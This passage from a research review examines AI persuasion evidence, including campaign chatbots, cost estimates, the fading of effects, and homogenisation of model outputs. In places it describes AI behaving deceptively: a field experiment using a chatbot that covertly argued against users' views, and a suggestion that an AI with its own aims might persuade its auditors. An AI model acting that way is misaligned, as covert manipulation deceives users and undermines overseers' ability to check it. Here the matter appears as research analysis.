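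They also compared the average number of claims with the average persuasive effect across 13 conditions, each of which was a group of human persuaders or a version of the AI. A line fitted to the logarithm of the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in effect between conditions (R² = 0.89). Because the line uses a logarithm, going from 5 claims to 10 adds as much to the predicted effect as going from 20 to 40.

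A correlation like this is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it. The researchers randomly assigned people to persuaders but didn't randomize the number of claims, and persuaders who made more claims also differed in other ways, such as how much they wrote. AI made more claims and was more persuasive than humans, which would produce a strong correlation even if the cause were something else about AI. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore analyzed humans and AI separately and found an R² of about 0.9 for each. But the human figure rests on only four groups, and four unrelated points would fit a line that well about 6% of the time.

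The debaters' results give reason to doubt that only the number of claims matters. Judging by the size of their improvement, they made about 4.6 claims per conversation after coaching, while the constrained AI made about 12. The AI had gained 4.2 points by going from 12 claims to 37. If a claim had the same effect whoever made it, the constrained AI should have beaten the debaters by about 3.5 points, but they tied. In a regression on individual conversations that included the constrained AI, humans were 1.4 points more persuasive than AI at the same number of claims, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. People seem to be at least as persuasive per claim as AI, perhaps because they choose better claims or do something else well.

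Word count and claim count can also change by different amounts. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of AI conversations about conspiracy theories, telling the model to be concise cut its words by 52% but its claims by only about a third. An experiment that separately varied the number of claims, the length of replies and the delay between them would reveal more about the cause than adding more conditions to the graph.

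Counting only accurate claims lowered R² to 0.75. The drop suggests that false claims persuade too, because if people responded only to true statements, accurate claims should have predicted persuasion at least as well as all claims did. This makes sense, since few people can check a statistic during a conversation. But the evidence is weak, because the usual 95% interval for an R² of 0.75 from 13 points runs from about 0.36 to 0.92. Some AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. Models do not seem to have to give up the advantage of making many claims in order to make fewer false ones.

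Liu and colleagues suggest instead that AI succeeds because it sounds more certain. In their quiz, Claude wrote about 70 words per question and its human rivals about 14. When they analysed five features of the text together, the number of words no longer clearly explained Claude's lead, but the frequency of words such as "completely" and "totally" still did. However, DeepSeek used such words even more often than Claude and was less persuasive, so sounding confident is not enough on its own either. A long list of facts may also be less useful in a quiz than in a debate about pensions.

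Newer models may make even more claims. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports 2.01 claims per message, compared with 0.70 in the 2025 British persuasion study by Hackenburg and colleagues, which used the same persuasion prompt and some of the same issues. The newer model is the most likely reason, but the studies differed in other ways too.

### How quickly the effect fades

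In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants from all four experiments the same questions again. The follow-up on policy opinions came a median of ten months after the first two experiments and five months after the third. AI's effect on those opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4. AI had kept about 15% of its effect and humans about 5%, and AI's lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 bonus about four and a half months later, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on how much they gave.

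The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up (published a plan for it before collecting the data), and people who answer a survey months later may differ from those who don't. But the follow-up covers a much longer period than earlier studies. Estimates of how much of the effect remained after one month ranged from about a third in the US election experiment to about half in Britain, the figure the researcher David Rand gave in Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). If an effect halved every month, only 3% would be left after five months and 0.1% after ten. The 15% in the newer study suggests that most of the change fades early and a small part lasts, although the studies used different models and issues.

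Changes to some beliefs may last longer than changes to opinions on policy. Linch cites a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and the reduction was still present two months later. A person who learns why a particular piece of evidence is wrong may have less reason to return to their old view than someone who has heard one side of a debate about the monarchy.

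The fading matters more or less depending on when people act. An effect that largely disappears within months could still change a vote if the conversation happens the day before an election, but it would do little to change a country's opinions over several years. Repeated conversations might renew the effect or add to it. They might also teach people to distrust the chatbot, as happened in the quiz when Claude argued for wrong answers. Nobody has yet tested repeated political persuasion over months.

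### A difference in kind or in volume

AI could persuade better than people in two ways. It could have a different kind of ability, such as finding arguments that no human would think of or reading a person's weaknesses from a few sentences. Or it could do what a good debater does, but more of it. A large advantage of the first kind should have partly remained when the AI wrote short, slow messages. Its tie with the coached debaters suggests that, on these policy issues, its advantage over experts came mostly from volume. The data would still fit an advantage of up to about 1.6 points from a different kind of ability.

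The constrained AI was about as persuasive as the coached debaters, whose effect of 9.7 points was about twice that of random laypeople. In short messages, then, AI seems to have roughly the skill of an elite debater, and anyone can use that skill without years of training. At full speed, AI also produces more text than any debater can type.

That volume also makes it harder for people to inspect the reasons they are given, which rational persuasion requires. A conversation with 37 claims in 14 minutes leaves about 23 seconds per claim, which also has to cover reading the rest of the text and writing replies. A person may be able to check any single claim, but nobody could check them all in that time. Someone worried about manipulation could reasonably object to this even if every claim were true, while someone who thinks more information is generally better could answer that the user can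 ask the chatbot to slow down or end the conversation.

The evidence for volume comes from opinions on policy and may not apply to donations. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test a constrained AI in the charity experiment. Participants there rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven ways of encouraging donations that the researchers asked about, including six that it was not instructed to use. The largest difference was in helping people plan their giving. The researchers also cite earlier work in which information-dense conversations were less effective at getting people to take political action.

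### Strangers, typing, for pay

The contest rules put the human persuaders at a disadvantage they would not always face outside the experiments. To stop them from using AI-written text, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, and the humans could not start typing until the other person had replied. A real campaign could give its volunteers prepared answers to paste in. This would not make them as fast as AI, but it would test how much of AI's lead comes from humans having to type their replies.

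All the conversations were also in writing, whereas canvassers normally use their voice, face and manner. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) found that AI could also persuade people in spoken conversations, but the test had only 24 participants and no human persuaders for comparison. Speech may not change the result much, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite studies in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text and attentive listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. But neither finding shows how persuasive people would be in person.

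The human persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to. Someone may need little convincing from a friend, a doctor or a union representative they already trust, and an experiment that matches strangers at random cannot measure this. Participants also did not know whether the persuader was a person or an AI, or what the persuader was trying to achieve. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that people are harder to persuade when a chatbot discloses its persuasive intent, so a campaign chatbot that had to do this might be less persuasive than the AI in these experiments.

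Finally, the participants were paid to take part, so the experiments tested whether AI could persuade people but not whether it could get their attention. The political scientist Felix Simon argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Linch puts current AI somewhere between the median human and the median professional at persuasion. His definition is much broader than the task in these experiments, since it includes building relationships, capturing attention and shaping what whole groups believe. His estimate is therefore consistent with AI beating professionals in a 14-minute typed conversation with a stranger.

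## Whether persuasion in experiments carries over to whole populations

Researchers can pay people to talk to a chatbot, but a campaign has to find people willing to talk to its chatbot. David Rand, who worked on the election experiments, says this is difficult, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), though he also expects chatbots to become an increasingly important part of campaigning. A ten-point shift among people who talked to a chatbot therefore doesn't mean there would be a ten-point shift across a country.

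### From one conversation to an electorate

To estimate the average shift in a population, one can multiply four numbers and subtract whatever the other side achieves:

average shift = (share reached × share who engage × effect per conversation × share of the effect that lasts) − opponents' shift

The share who engage is the fraction of people reached who have a conversation. The opponents' shift is the result of the same calculation for rival campaigns.

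Some American campaigns have produced real numbers for this formula. Before the November 2026 midterms, they had AI chatbots text voters and answer anyone who replied. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, a campaign gives a supplier its speeches, press releases and website, and the chatbot sticks to that material. The campaign can read the transcripts. One supplier also rates each voter from 0 (despises the candidate) to 100 (ready to work for the campaign).

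Marty Santalucia, a partner at the Democratic firm Vector Political, told CBS News that his firm had sent over 3 million texts in this election cycle, leading to over 35,000 conversations. So about 1.2% of the texts produced a conversation. If each conversation moved the voter by 10 points, the average shift per message sent was:

(35,000 / 3,000,000) × 10 ≈ 0.12 points

If a third of the effect lasted until the election, 0.04 points would remain. If a quarter of the electorate each received one of the texts, the average effect across the whole electorate would be about 0.01 points, before subtracting the effect of rival campaigns.

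Other campaigns may get slightly more replies. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, had about 400 conversations from 23,000 texts, or 1.7%, according to his campaign. That rate would raise the shift per message to 0.17 points.

The 10-point figure comes from experiments, not these campaigns. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) cites earlier effects on attitudes of 10 percentage points or more, and reports sizable effects on political behaviour in its own experiments. But the figure could be too high for campaign texts. In a demonstration that CBS News tried, the chatbot's first message named the campaign it worked for, and *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found people are harder to persuade when they know a chatbot intends to persuade them. Some of the 35,000 conversations may also have been very short. On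 the other hand, Santalucia said 10% to 20% of the people who reply stay for at least an hour. Those conversations are much longer than the ones in the experiments and might move people further.

The calculation also treats the people who reply as similar to the participants in the experiments. If most people who reply already support the candidate, the chatbot can do little to increase their support. The calculation leaves out anyone whom a persuaded voter later persuades, and it counts every text as reaching a different person, although campaigns often text the same people repeatedly.

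It also assumes that the texts have no effect on the almost 99% of recipients who don't reply. If unanswered texts put these people off the candidate by an average of just 0.12 points, the campaign would gain nothing. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, point out that most research on AI persuasion studies people who have no choice about seeing the message, and leaves aside whether they regard such outreach as legitimate. Some voters in West Virginia evidently had doubts, because Parsi says he personally called everyone who expressed concern about the chatbot.

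A campaign's average effect is the share of people who engage multiplied by the effect of each conversation, so doubling either one gives the same gain. Engagement has far more room to grow. In the British contests with experts, replacing an elite debater with AI raised the effect per conversation by about half. If 12% of people replied instead of 1.2%, the average shift would be ten times as large. Developers mostly test how persuasive their models are once a conversation has started, which is easier to measure than engagement but probably isn't what limits campaigns today.

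### What it costs to persuade one voter

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tried to measure both engagement and persuasion. They drew on the political scientist John Zaller's point that a voter has to receive a message before deciding whether to accept it. Two survey experiments with just over 10,400 people tested acceptance. The researchers then bought advertisements to find out what it costs to get people to talk to a chatbot.

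In the first experiment, from December 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Other participants watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case, or a video about something else. On an average of three questions with five-point scales, the chatbot raised support by 0.36 points and the teacher by 0.35. Five weeks later, the effects were 0.21 and 0.20. Whether the chatbot introduced itself as an AI or a human made no detectable difference.

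The second experiment compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with real 30- to 60-second campaign advertisements on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. The chatbot was slightly less persuasive than the advertisements on one of the two measures and no more persuasive on the other. Newer models have since become more persuasive than such advertisements, as Chen and colleagues found in their 2026 comparison of seven models, but a better model improves only acceptance.

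To estimate the cost of getting people to receive the message, the researchers ran advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to a chatbot. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations in which the person wrote anything. When they offered $1 for taking part, they spent $264.35 on advertisements and gift cards and got 102 conversations. They also estimated the cost of recruiting people through Prolific, the website that supplied the participants for their experiments. Running the model added about five cents per conversation.

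The table shows how they turned these prices into a cost per persuaded voter, meaning one additional supporter of the policy. The last column is the cost of one contact divided by its lasting effect. For the chatbot, they assumed a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, roughly the effect that remained on the tuition question after five weeks in the first experiment.

| How the campaign reaches people | Cost per contact | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
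|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement that viewers cannot skip | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Chatbot, through a Meta advertisement | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, through a Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

The chatbot looks cheaper mainly because the researchers assumed that it would keep its full effect outside the experiment, while a video shown as a YouTube advertisement would have only 1% of the effect it had in a survey experiment. They had asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners to estimate this percentage for video. The median answer was 14%, and the answers ranged from 1% to 60%. The researchers chose the lowest because experts tend to overestimate persuasion.

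With the median answer of 14%, the advertisement would have a lasting effect of 0.7 points and cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any of the chatbot conversations. The chatbot's effect should probably be discounted too, since the researchers noticed that people from Meta were less willing to engage with it than people from Prolific. The discount should be smaller than for advertisements, because a campaign pays for an advertisement even if the viewer looks away, while the chatbot prices include only people who wrote something to it. But if conversations through the unpaid Meta advertisement had less than about three quarters of the effect found in the experiment, they would cost more than $100 per persuaded voter.

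Chen and colleagues acknowledge this imbalance, but their main conclusion is about scale. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the US, so talking to all of them would win only about 5,500 supporters. Showing the Meta advertisement to 130 million Americans, about half of all adults, might produce 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 supporters. Even this may be optimistic, because the advertisements came from a university, and people tend to trust survey invitations from universities more than those from other senders. A month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million people and win 21,000 supporters under the 1% assumption, or about 290,000 under the 14% assumption.

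The researchers concluded in 2025 that chatbots did not pose a substantially greater threat of mass persuasion than existing methods. They warned that this could change as models improved and more people used them. They also studied only single conversations with a chatbot that people had to seek out.

### Persuasion by a chatbot people already use

Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. These people already use chatbots for things like homework, recipes or work emails, so no one would have to recruit them. If whoever controls such a chatbot could make it persuade its users during these conversations, the share who engage might be close to 100%.

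Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert persuasion by a chatbot in a preregistered field experiment with 3,160 people. Some used a custom-built chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. Others used an unmodified chatbot. A third group used the unmodified chatbot and then had one conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

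Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36. On a question about the policy with two possible answers, these effects correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

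The small average effect is hard to interpret without knowing how often the policy came up, because the average includes everyone who used the modified chatbot, even those who never mentioned the policy. If one user in ten discussed it and only those users' views shifted, they would have shifted by 0.34 standard deviations, almost as much as in the open conversation. The obstacle to stealth persuasion would then be that users rarely raise a relevant topic. If nearly everyone discussed the policy several times, the same average would mean that stealth persuasion hardly works even when the topic comes up.

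The distinction matters little for predicting this chatbot's effect on a population, because some people in any population will never raise the topic. It does matter for other chatbots and topics. A chatbot that steered conversations towards a policy might have a larger effect than one that waited for users to raise it. So might one that argued about something people ask about constantly, such as the candidates in the last week of an election campaign.

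An effect of 0.034 is also hard to distinguish from no effect. If the three groups were equally large and the analysis ignored people's initial attitudes, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.05 to 0.12, and adjusting for those attitudes would narrow it. But even the top of that range is only a third of the open conversation's effect, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the two.

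Timing may explain a little of the difference. The open conversation came after the eight weeks, so its effect had less time to fade than that of an argument read in the first week. No group received open persuasion repeatedly, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if people chose to discuss politics with a chatbot every day and knew which side it was on.

Kalla's result is somewhat less reassuring about the population than about the individual user. If the estimate of 1 percentage point is right, a company that did the same thing with a chatbot used by 50 million people in one country would move about 500,000 of them to the other side of the question. Per person reached, that effect is roughly eight times the 0.12 points from a campaign text, and the company would not have to pay for advertising. However, only the developer or someone who had gained control of the chatbot could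 do this, and they would have to keep it secret from the users and most of the staff.

Conversations in which the chatbot isn't trying to persuade anyone may have even less influence on behaviour. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to the Against Malaria Foundation. Discussing the decision with ChatGPT or with another person didn't change how much they gave. By contrast, Claude raised donations in the British charity experiment, where it was instructed to. The advice experiment had only about 150 people per group and could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, its result is a reason not to assume that each of the millions of daily chatbot conversations moves someone by ten points.

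### The American midterms of 2026

The midterm elections on 3 November 2026 followed months of warnings about AI. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found close to 300 AI-generated advertisements by the last weekend of the campaign. Sponsors had spent over $187 million promoting them, compared with about $50,000 on AI-generated advertisements in 2024.

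Republicans sponsored most of these advertisements, but the Democrats won in a landslide, as many polls had predicted. Two of the winning Democrats were Abdul El-Sayed in Michigan and James Talarico in Texas. One video had shown El-Sayed laughing at cards that read "Celebrate 9/11", and another had shown Talarico defacing a Bible with a crayon.

Foreign campaigns seem to have had trouble finding an audience. The analysis firm Graphika found that three groups of China-linked accounts on X got most of their attention from within their own circles. A Russian operation called Doppelgänger posted more than 150,000 times on X and used over 1,000 automated accounts to boost the posts, but it also targeted elections in Israel and France. OpenAI reported that a campaign linked to Iran had published about 100 articles under false names since July 2025, mostly about US-Iran relations rather than the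 midterms.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if AI is more persuasive than the best humans, and every campaign and intelligence agency can use it, its effects should be visible. He finds no evidence of them. This is a fair challenge to anyone who expected AI to dominate elections as soon as it beat debaters in an experiment.

Election results are a poor way to detect persuasion. Nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without the advertisements. They might have lost by more, or by less if voters found the advertisements manipulative. Campaigns may also spend most in the races they fear losing, which would make effective advertisements look useless. Opinion polls are often wrong by several points, so they could not reliably detect an effect of half a point. The midterms are therefore evidence against very large effects, but they provide little evidence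 about whether there was a small effect or none.

Campaigns in 2026 also mostly used a different technology from the one in the experiments. A fake video of a candidate is a single message and can't answer a viewer's objections as a chatbot can. Researchers and campaign strategists found that many of the advertisements altered real pictures or showed scenes too absurd to believe. Few voters talked with a campaign's chatbot, and Katie Harbath, a consultant who has worked in Republican politics and at Facebook, told CBS News that campaigns still seemed to be experimenting with chatbots. The lack of a visible effect in 2026 may therefore show only that campaigns had hardly begun to use AI the way that worked in experiments.

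Some foreign operations may also have gone unnoticed. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told CNA that people who were targeted have a reason not to publicise it. Saifuddin Ahmed, who studies deepfakes, thinks the bigger threat is a slow loss of trust in institutions, partly because people can dismiss real evidence as fake. An election result would not reveal that loss.

### What AI changes at scale

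AI could change political persuasion by lowering its cost, even if each conversation were no more effective than one with a good volunteer. But the saving is smaller than it looks. Chen and colleagues paid $3.68 for each conversation through the unpaid Meta advertisement. Only five cents of that went on the model, and almost all the rest went on getting people's attention, which AI did not make cheaper. Free AI would have reduced the cost of a persuaded voter by only about a dollar.

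Using AI saves the wages of the people who would otherwise hold the conversations. At an assumed $20 an hour, a 14-minute conversation costs $4.67 in wages, so a human version of the Meta campaign would have cost about $8.30 per conversation, more than twice as much as the AI version. The saving grows with the length of the conversation. If 10% to 20% of Vector's 35,000 conversations lasted an hour, as Santalucia's figures suggest, paying people the same wage to hold those conversations alone would have cost $70,000 to $140,000.

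AI can also hold many conversations at once. The professional canvassers in the British experiments had talked to a median of about 10,000 people over their careers. Vector's chatbots had more than three times as many conversations in one election cycle, and according to CBS News such systems can hold thousands in a day. This speed matters because persuasion fades. A chatbot could have all its conversations in the last two days before a vote, while a team of volunteers has to spread them over months.

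The number of conversations could become much larger. American campaigns send billions of text messages in each election cycle, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. If chatbots handled the replies to one billion of them, a rate of 1.2% would mean about 12 million conversations. The rate could well fall if voters received more such texts and started ignoring them. But Jessica Alter, a co-founder of the Democratic-aligned group Tech for Campaigns, thinks that chatbots can reach voters who would never talk to an organiser at the door.

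Finally, one supplier can be behind many of these conversations. When it changes a chatbot's instructions, the change can take effect in every conversation at once, and so can a mistake or an unintended slant. A thousand volunteers would each make the same case slightly differently. Some would soften a claim they doubted, and one might tell a journalist about a dishonest script.

A supplier can also learn from all the conversations together. If it randomly varied the arguments and measured voters' opinions afterwards, it could find out within days which arguments work. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues used data of this kind to train models to persuade, although commercial models became only slightly more persuasive.

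Having one supplier also makes oversight easier. Nobody can monitor everything volunteers say on doorsteps, but a supplier keeps transcripts and can add the same safeguard to every conversation. Vector, for example, uses a second chatbot to check the first one's answers. Whether this protects voters depends on who can inspect the transcripts. Most US states don't even require campaigns to tell people they are texting with AI.

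### How much small effects matter

People who think the risk is overstated can point out that campaigns have always struggled to change votes. Chen and colleagues cite Joshua Kalla and David Broockman's 2018 analysis of 49 field experiments, which found that campaign contact has minimal persuasive effects in general elections. Even with new technology, people have limited attention, as Simon stresses, and many have already made up their minds.

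The two researchers' other work complicates this argument, because they have also found that deep canvassing, which involves long, attentive conversations on the doorstep, can reduce prejudice for months. Human campaigns could seldom afford many such conversations. Santalucia says that Vector trained its chatbot to imitate this method. It is still unclear whether a typed conversation with a machine works as well as a visit, but the poor record of leaflets and phone calls is not a reliable guide.

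Rival campaigns are a second obstacle, because their effects roughly cancel if both sides reach the same number of people with equally persuasive chatbots. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* raises the possibility that contests could depend on who has access to the most powerful AI. At today's rates of engagement, though, a better chatbot would add little. If 1.2% of people replied to each campaign's chatbot, and one moved those people by 10 points and the other by 7, the stronger campaign would gain less than 0.04 points overall. The advantage would matter more where only one side can campaign freely, or where a government controls the chatbots.

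Small effects can still decide close elections. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of almost 6 million in 2000. Suppose two candidates are 1,000 votes apart in a race with a million voters. Each voter who switches to the trailing candidate narrows the gap by two votes, so about 500 switches would erase it. If one conversation in ten produced a switch, the trailing candidate would need 5,000 conversations. At Vector's reply rate, that would take about 430,000 texts, which a firm that can send 3 million could manage.

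The result depends heavily on the switching rate. Rand told AFP, in a report published by Vanguard, that roughly one in ten participants in Canada and Poland changed their voting intention, compared with about one in 25 in the US. At the American rate, the campaign would need 12,500 conversations and more than a million texts, or more than one per voter. Rand also warned that voting intentions are not the same as votes. Many other factors, including the weather, could also decide a race this close. And a campaign does not know in advance which races will be this close, so it would have to spend the same effort in many places where it made no difference.

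People who take the risk seriously also expect repeated use to make chatbots more persuasive. In 2025, Chen and colleagues thought this very likely, because users would come to trust a chatbot and feel that they had a relationship with it. Kalla's experiment gives little support to that prediction for a chatbot that hides its purpose, at least over eight weeks, but it does not rule out the effect for someone who has confided in the same companion for years. Santalucia described one woman who told a campaign's chatbot about coming to terms with her parents' racism and wrote that she had never shared this with anyone. One story from a supplier is weak evidence, but it suggests that some people will trust a chatbot within an hour, even when they know that a campaign is using it.

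The population average is the wrong measure when the people being persuaded have unusual power. If a chatbot changed one minister's mind, average opinion would barely change, but policy might. The final Code of Practice covers this case, because it mentions high-stakes decision-makers as well as large populations. Getting people to engage may also be less of a problem here, since an official who uses an AI system to summarise documents is already interacting with it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* also raises the possibility that an AI system with its own aims could try to persuade its auditors.

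The evidence about officials is indirect. In the British experiments, 48% of participants who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group. AI's lead over humans was smaller among participants who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0. An official would usually know more than either group and would also hear from colleagues, lobbyists and opponents before deciding. But a busy official may know very little about a minor agenda item and have nobody else to ask. Researchers could study this by giving civil servants or local councillors realistic decisions and an AI adviser that secretly favoured one option, then asking them to justify their choice to a colleague who had not used the adviser.

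## Homogenisation and oversimplification of knowledge

In nearly all the experiments described so far, researchers gave a model something to argue for. A model can homogenise and oversimplify knowledge without such a goal, as when the pupils all got the same summary of the causes of the First World War. A single answer can be oversimplified, but measuring homogenisation requires comparing many answers.

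Most research on homogenisation and oversimplification comes from studies of creativity, writing, learning and science communication, although the first draft of the Code placed them under persuasion and manipulation. Researchers in all four fields have had trouble deciding what to compare AI with.

### Wording, ideas, claims and opinions

Suppose 100 residents use the same assistant to write to their council about a ban on wood-burning stoves. Their letters could become more alike in wording, for example if they all "urge the council to consider" something. More of them could also suggest the same idea, such as a grant for new heaters, repeat the same factual claim, such as a particular figure for soot emissions, or express the same opinion, such as support for the ban. Any of these can happen without the others. Letters with the same phrases can take opposite sides, and people who agree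 about the ban may have very different reasons.

*Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) draws similar distinctions, since essays may converge in their claims, themes, examples, narrative elements or phrasing. In the best-known early result, Doshi and Hauser found in 2024 that access to a model's ideas improved individual stories but made them more similar to one another, according to *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026). The same review describes two other studies. In one, by Padmakumar and He, people who wrote argumentative essays with a model produced a less varied set of essays. In the other, by Anderson and colleagues, people who brainstormed with a model felt more productive, but the group's ideas became more alike.

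Texts can become more alike in wording without becoming more alike in content or losing knowledge. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* reports that Sourati and colleagues analysed 880,000 texts and found that language models made writing more uniform and less complex but left the core content the same.

How far a person's writing changes also depends on what they do with the assistant's text. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) cites research finding that students who had enjoyed writing before AI tended to add their own thinking, while those who had struggled were more likely to adopt the text wholesale. If so, AI may homogenise the work of weaker writers most, and they may also gain the most from using AI.

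Some uniformity in language is useful, for example across safety manuals. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) uses a mathematical model to examine when shared assistance standardises language helpfully and when it removes too much variety. In the model, writers who share an assistant can end up with very little variety, especially if later versions of the assistant learn from text that earlier versions helped to write. Writers' own preferences and personalised assistants can preserve variety. Personalisation added little to persuasion in the British experiments, but it may matter more for linguistic variety.

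### Two measures of variety

One common measure is average pairwise similarity. Researchers have a language model turn each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with related meanings get similar lists. They treat two lists, a and b, as arrows and calculate the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Fifty answers form 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs, and the average over those pairs measures how similar the answers are as a set. The method is quick, and nobody has to decide which answers count as the same. However, it doesn't separate the levels in the stove example, so two answers can score high because they share a topic and a format, even if they express different ideas.

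The other measure is the effective number of distinct answers. Researchers sort the answers into groups with the same meaning, find the share p of each group, and calculate:

H = −Σ p ln p

effective number = exp(H)

H is the Shannon entropy, which is higher when the answers are spread more evenly over more groups. For ten equally common answers, each answer's share p is 0.1, so H = −10 × 0.1 × ln 0.1 ≈ 2.303 and exp(H) = 10. For two answers with shares of 90% and 10%, H ≈ 0.095 + 0.230 = 0.325 and exp(H) ≈ 1.4. This set is only slightly more varied than one in which everyone gives the same answer, for which exp(H) = 1.

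A set with an effective number of 20 is twice as varied as one with 10, which makes this measure easier to interpret than H itself. But the effective number can obscure a dominant answer. If half of all people give one answer and the rest divide evenly among ten others, the effective number is about 6.3, which suggests variety, so the share of the most common answer is also worth checking. The result also depends on how finely someone sorts the answers. "Time is a river" and "time is a stream" could count as one metaphor or two.

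### Whether models repeat the same ideas

For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests based on real chatbot conversations. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average pairwise similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. Asked to describe a range of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our", and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen gave an identical motto for a self-help page. If different companies' models give much the same answers, people cannot restore variety simply by choosing different assistants.

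Whether a similarity of 0.8 is high depends on the comparison. Jiang and colleagues gave only one reference point, randomly paired answers, which scored between 0.1 and 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that answers to unrelated requests share no topic, vocabulary or format, so any two sensible answers to the same request would look similar by comparison. In the current version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues call the random pairs a reference for the scale and "not a matched baseline".

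Schaeffer and colleagues used answers from 43 models in the original study to build a stricter comparison. They examined pairs of answers that met the same request with different ideas, such as one metaphor of time as a river and another of time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified different ideas. Jiang and colleagues had reported that 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a text generation method that is supposed to increase variety. Pairs in the original comparison therefore exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. Some convergence remains, but much less than the original comparison suggested.

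How varied models' metaphors for time appear depends heavily on the measure. In an earlier version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues reported that the answers formed two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new answers from 15 models and had another model label what each compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers and a weaver in 13.6%. The effective number was 6.23, partly because 132 answers offered several metaphors. Among the 617 answers that settled on one, 85% chose the river and the effective number was 1.86. Time also drew some of the least varied answers of the 12 topics they tried, so these results are a poor guide to the other topics.

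Jiang and colleagues also pooled all 1,250 answers to each request, picked the 50 most similar to one another, and found that about eight models had written them. The count would be one if every model had its own distinct way of answering, and Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that it would be about 22 if nothing distinguished the models. Eight is some way from both, and nobody has worked out what count to expect from 25 truly different authors given the same task.

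Neither group measured how people answer the same requests, which is the most serious gap. People have compared time to a river since at least Heraclitus, so a model that often does the same may be reproducing human habits accurately. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but suspected that AI had written most of those they received. As people use AI more, it will become harder to find out how varied their writing would have been without it.

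The tests also leave out the details that real users provide. A person who wants a wedding speech usually mentions names and anecdotes, which should make the speech different from other people's. Comparing fifty answers to the same bare request therefore probably overstates how similar the results are in ordinary use, at least where people have details to add.

Changing the request can also help. Schaeffer and colleagues told models, for example, to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose. The most common idea then fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the labelling model could classify. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and more answers became impossible to classify. The instructions clearly changed the embeddings, but the evidence that they produced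 more ideas is weak. A provider could still easily add such an instruction without users seeing it.

### The range of factual claims

A shortage of facts matters more to most people than a shortage of metaphors. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) asked 27 models about 155 topics, including general ones such as democracy, as well as events and public figures from 12 countries. They put each topic into 200 request templates, collected 1.7 million answers, and had a model break these into 70 million claims. They then grouped claims that implied each other and calculated the effective number of groups for each topic.

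If a model makes many rare claims, a sample of a fixed size will miss many of them and make the model look less varied than it is. Wright and colleagues corrected for this by estimating what share of each model's claims they had sampled, then shrinking the larger samples until the estimated shares matched. Their grouping of claims was good, but they estimate that it left out about 14% of the claims that belonged in a group.

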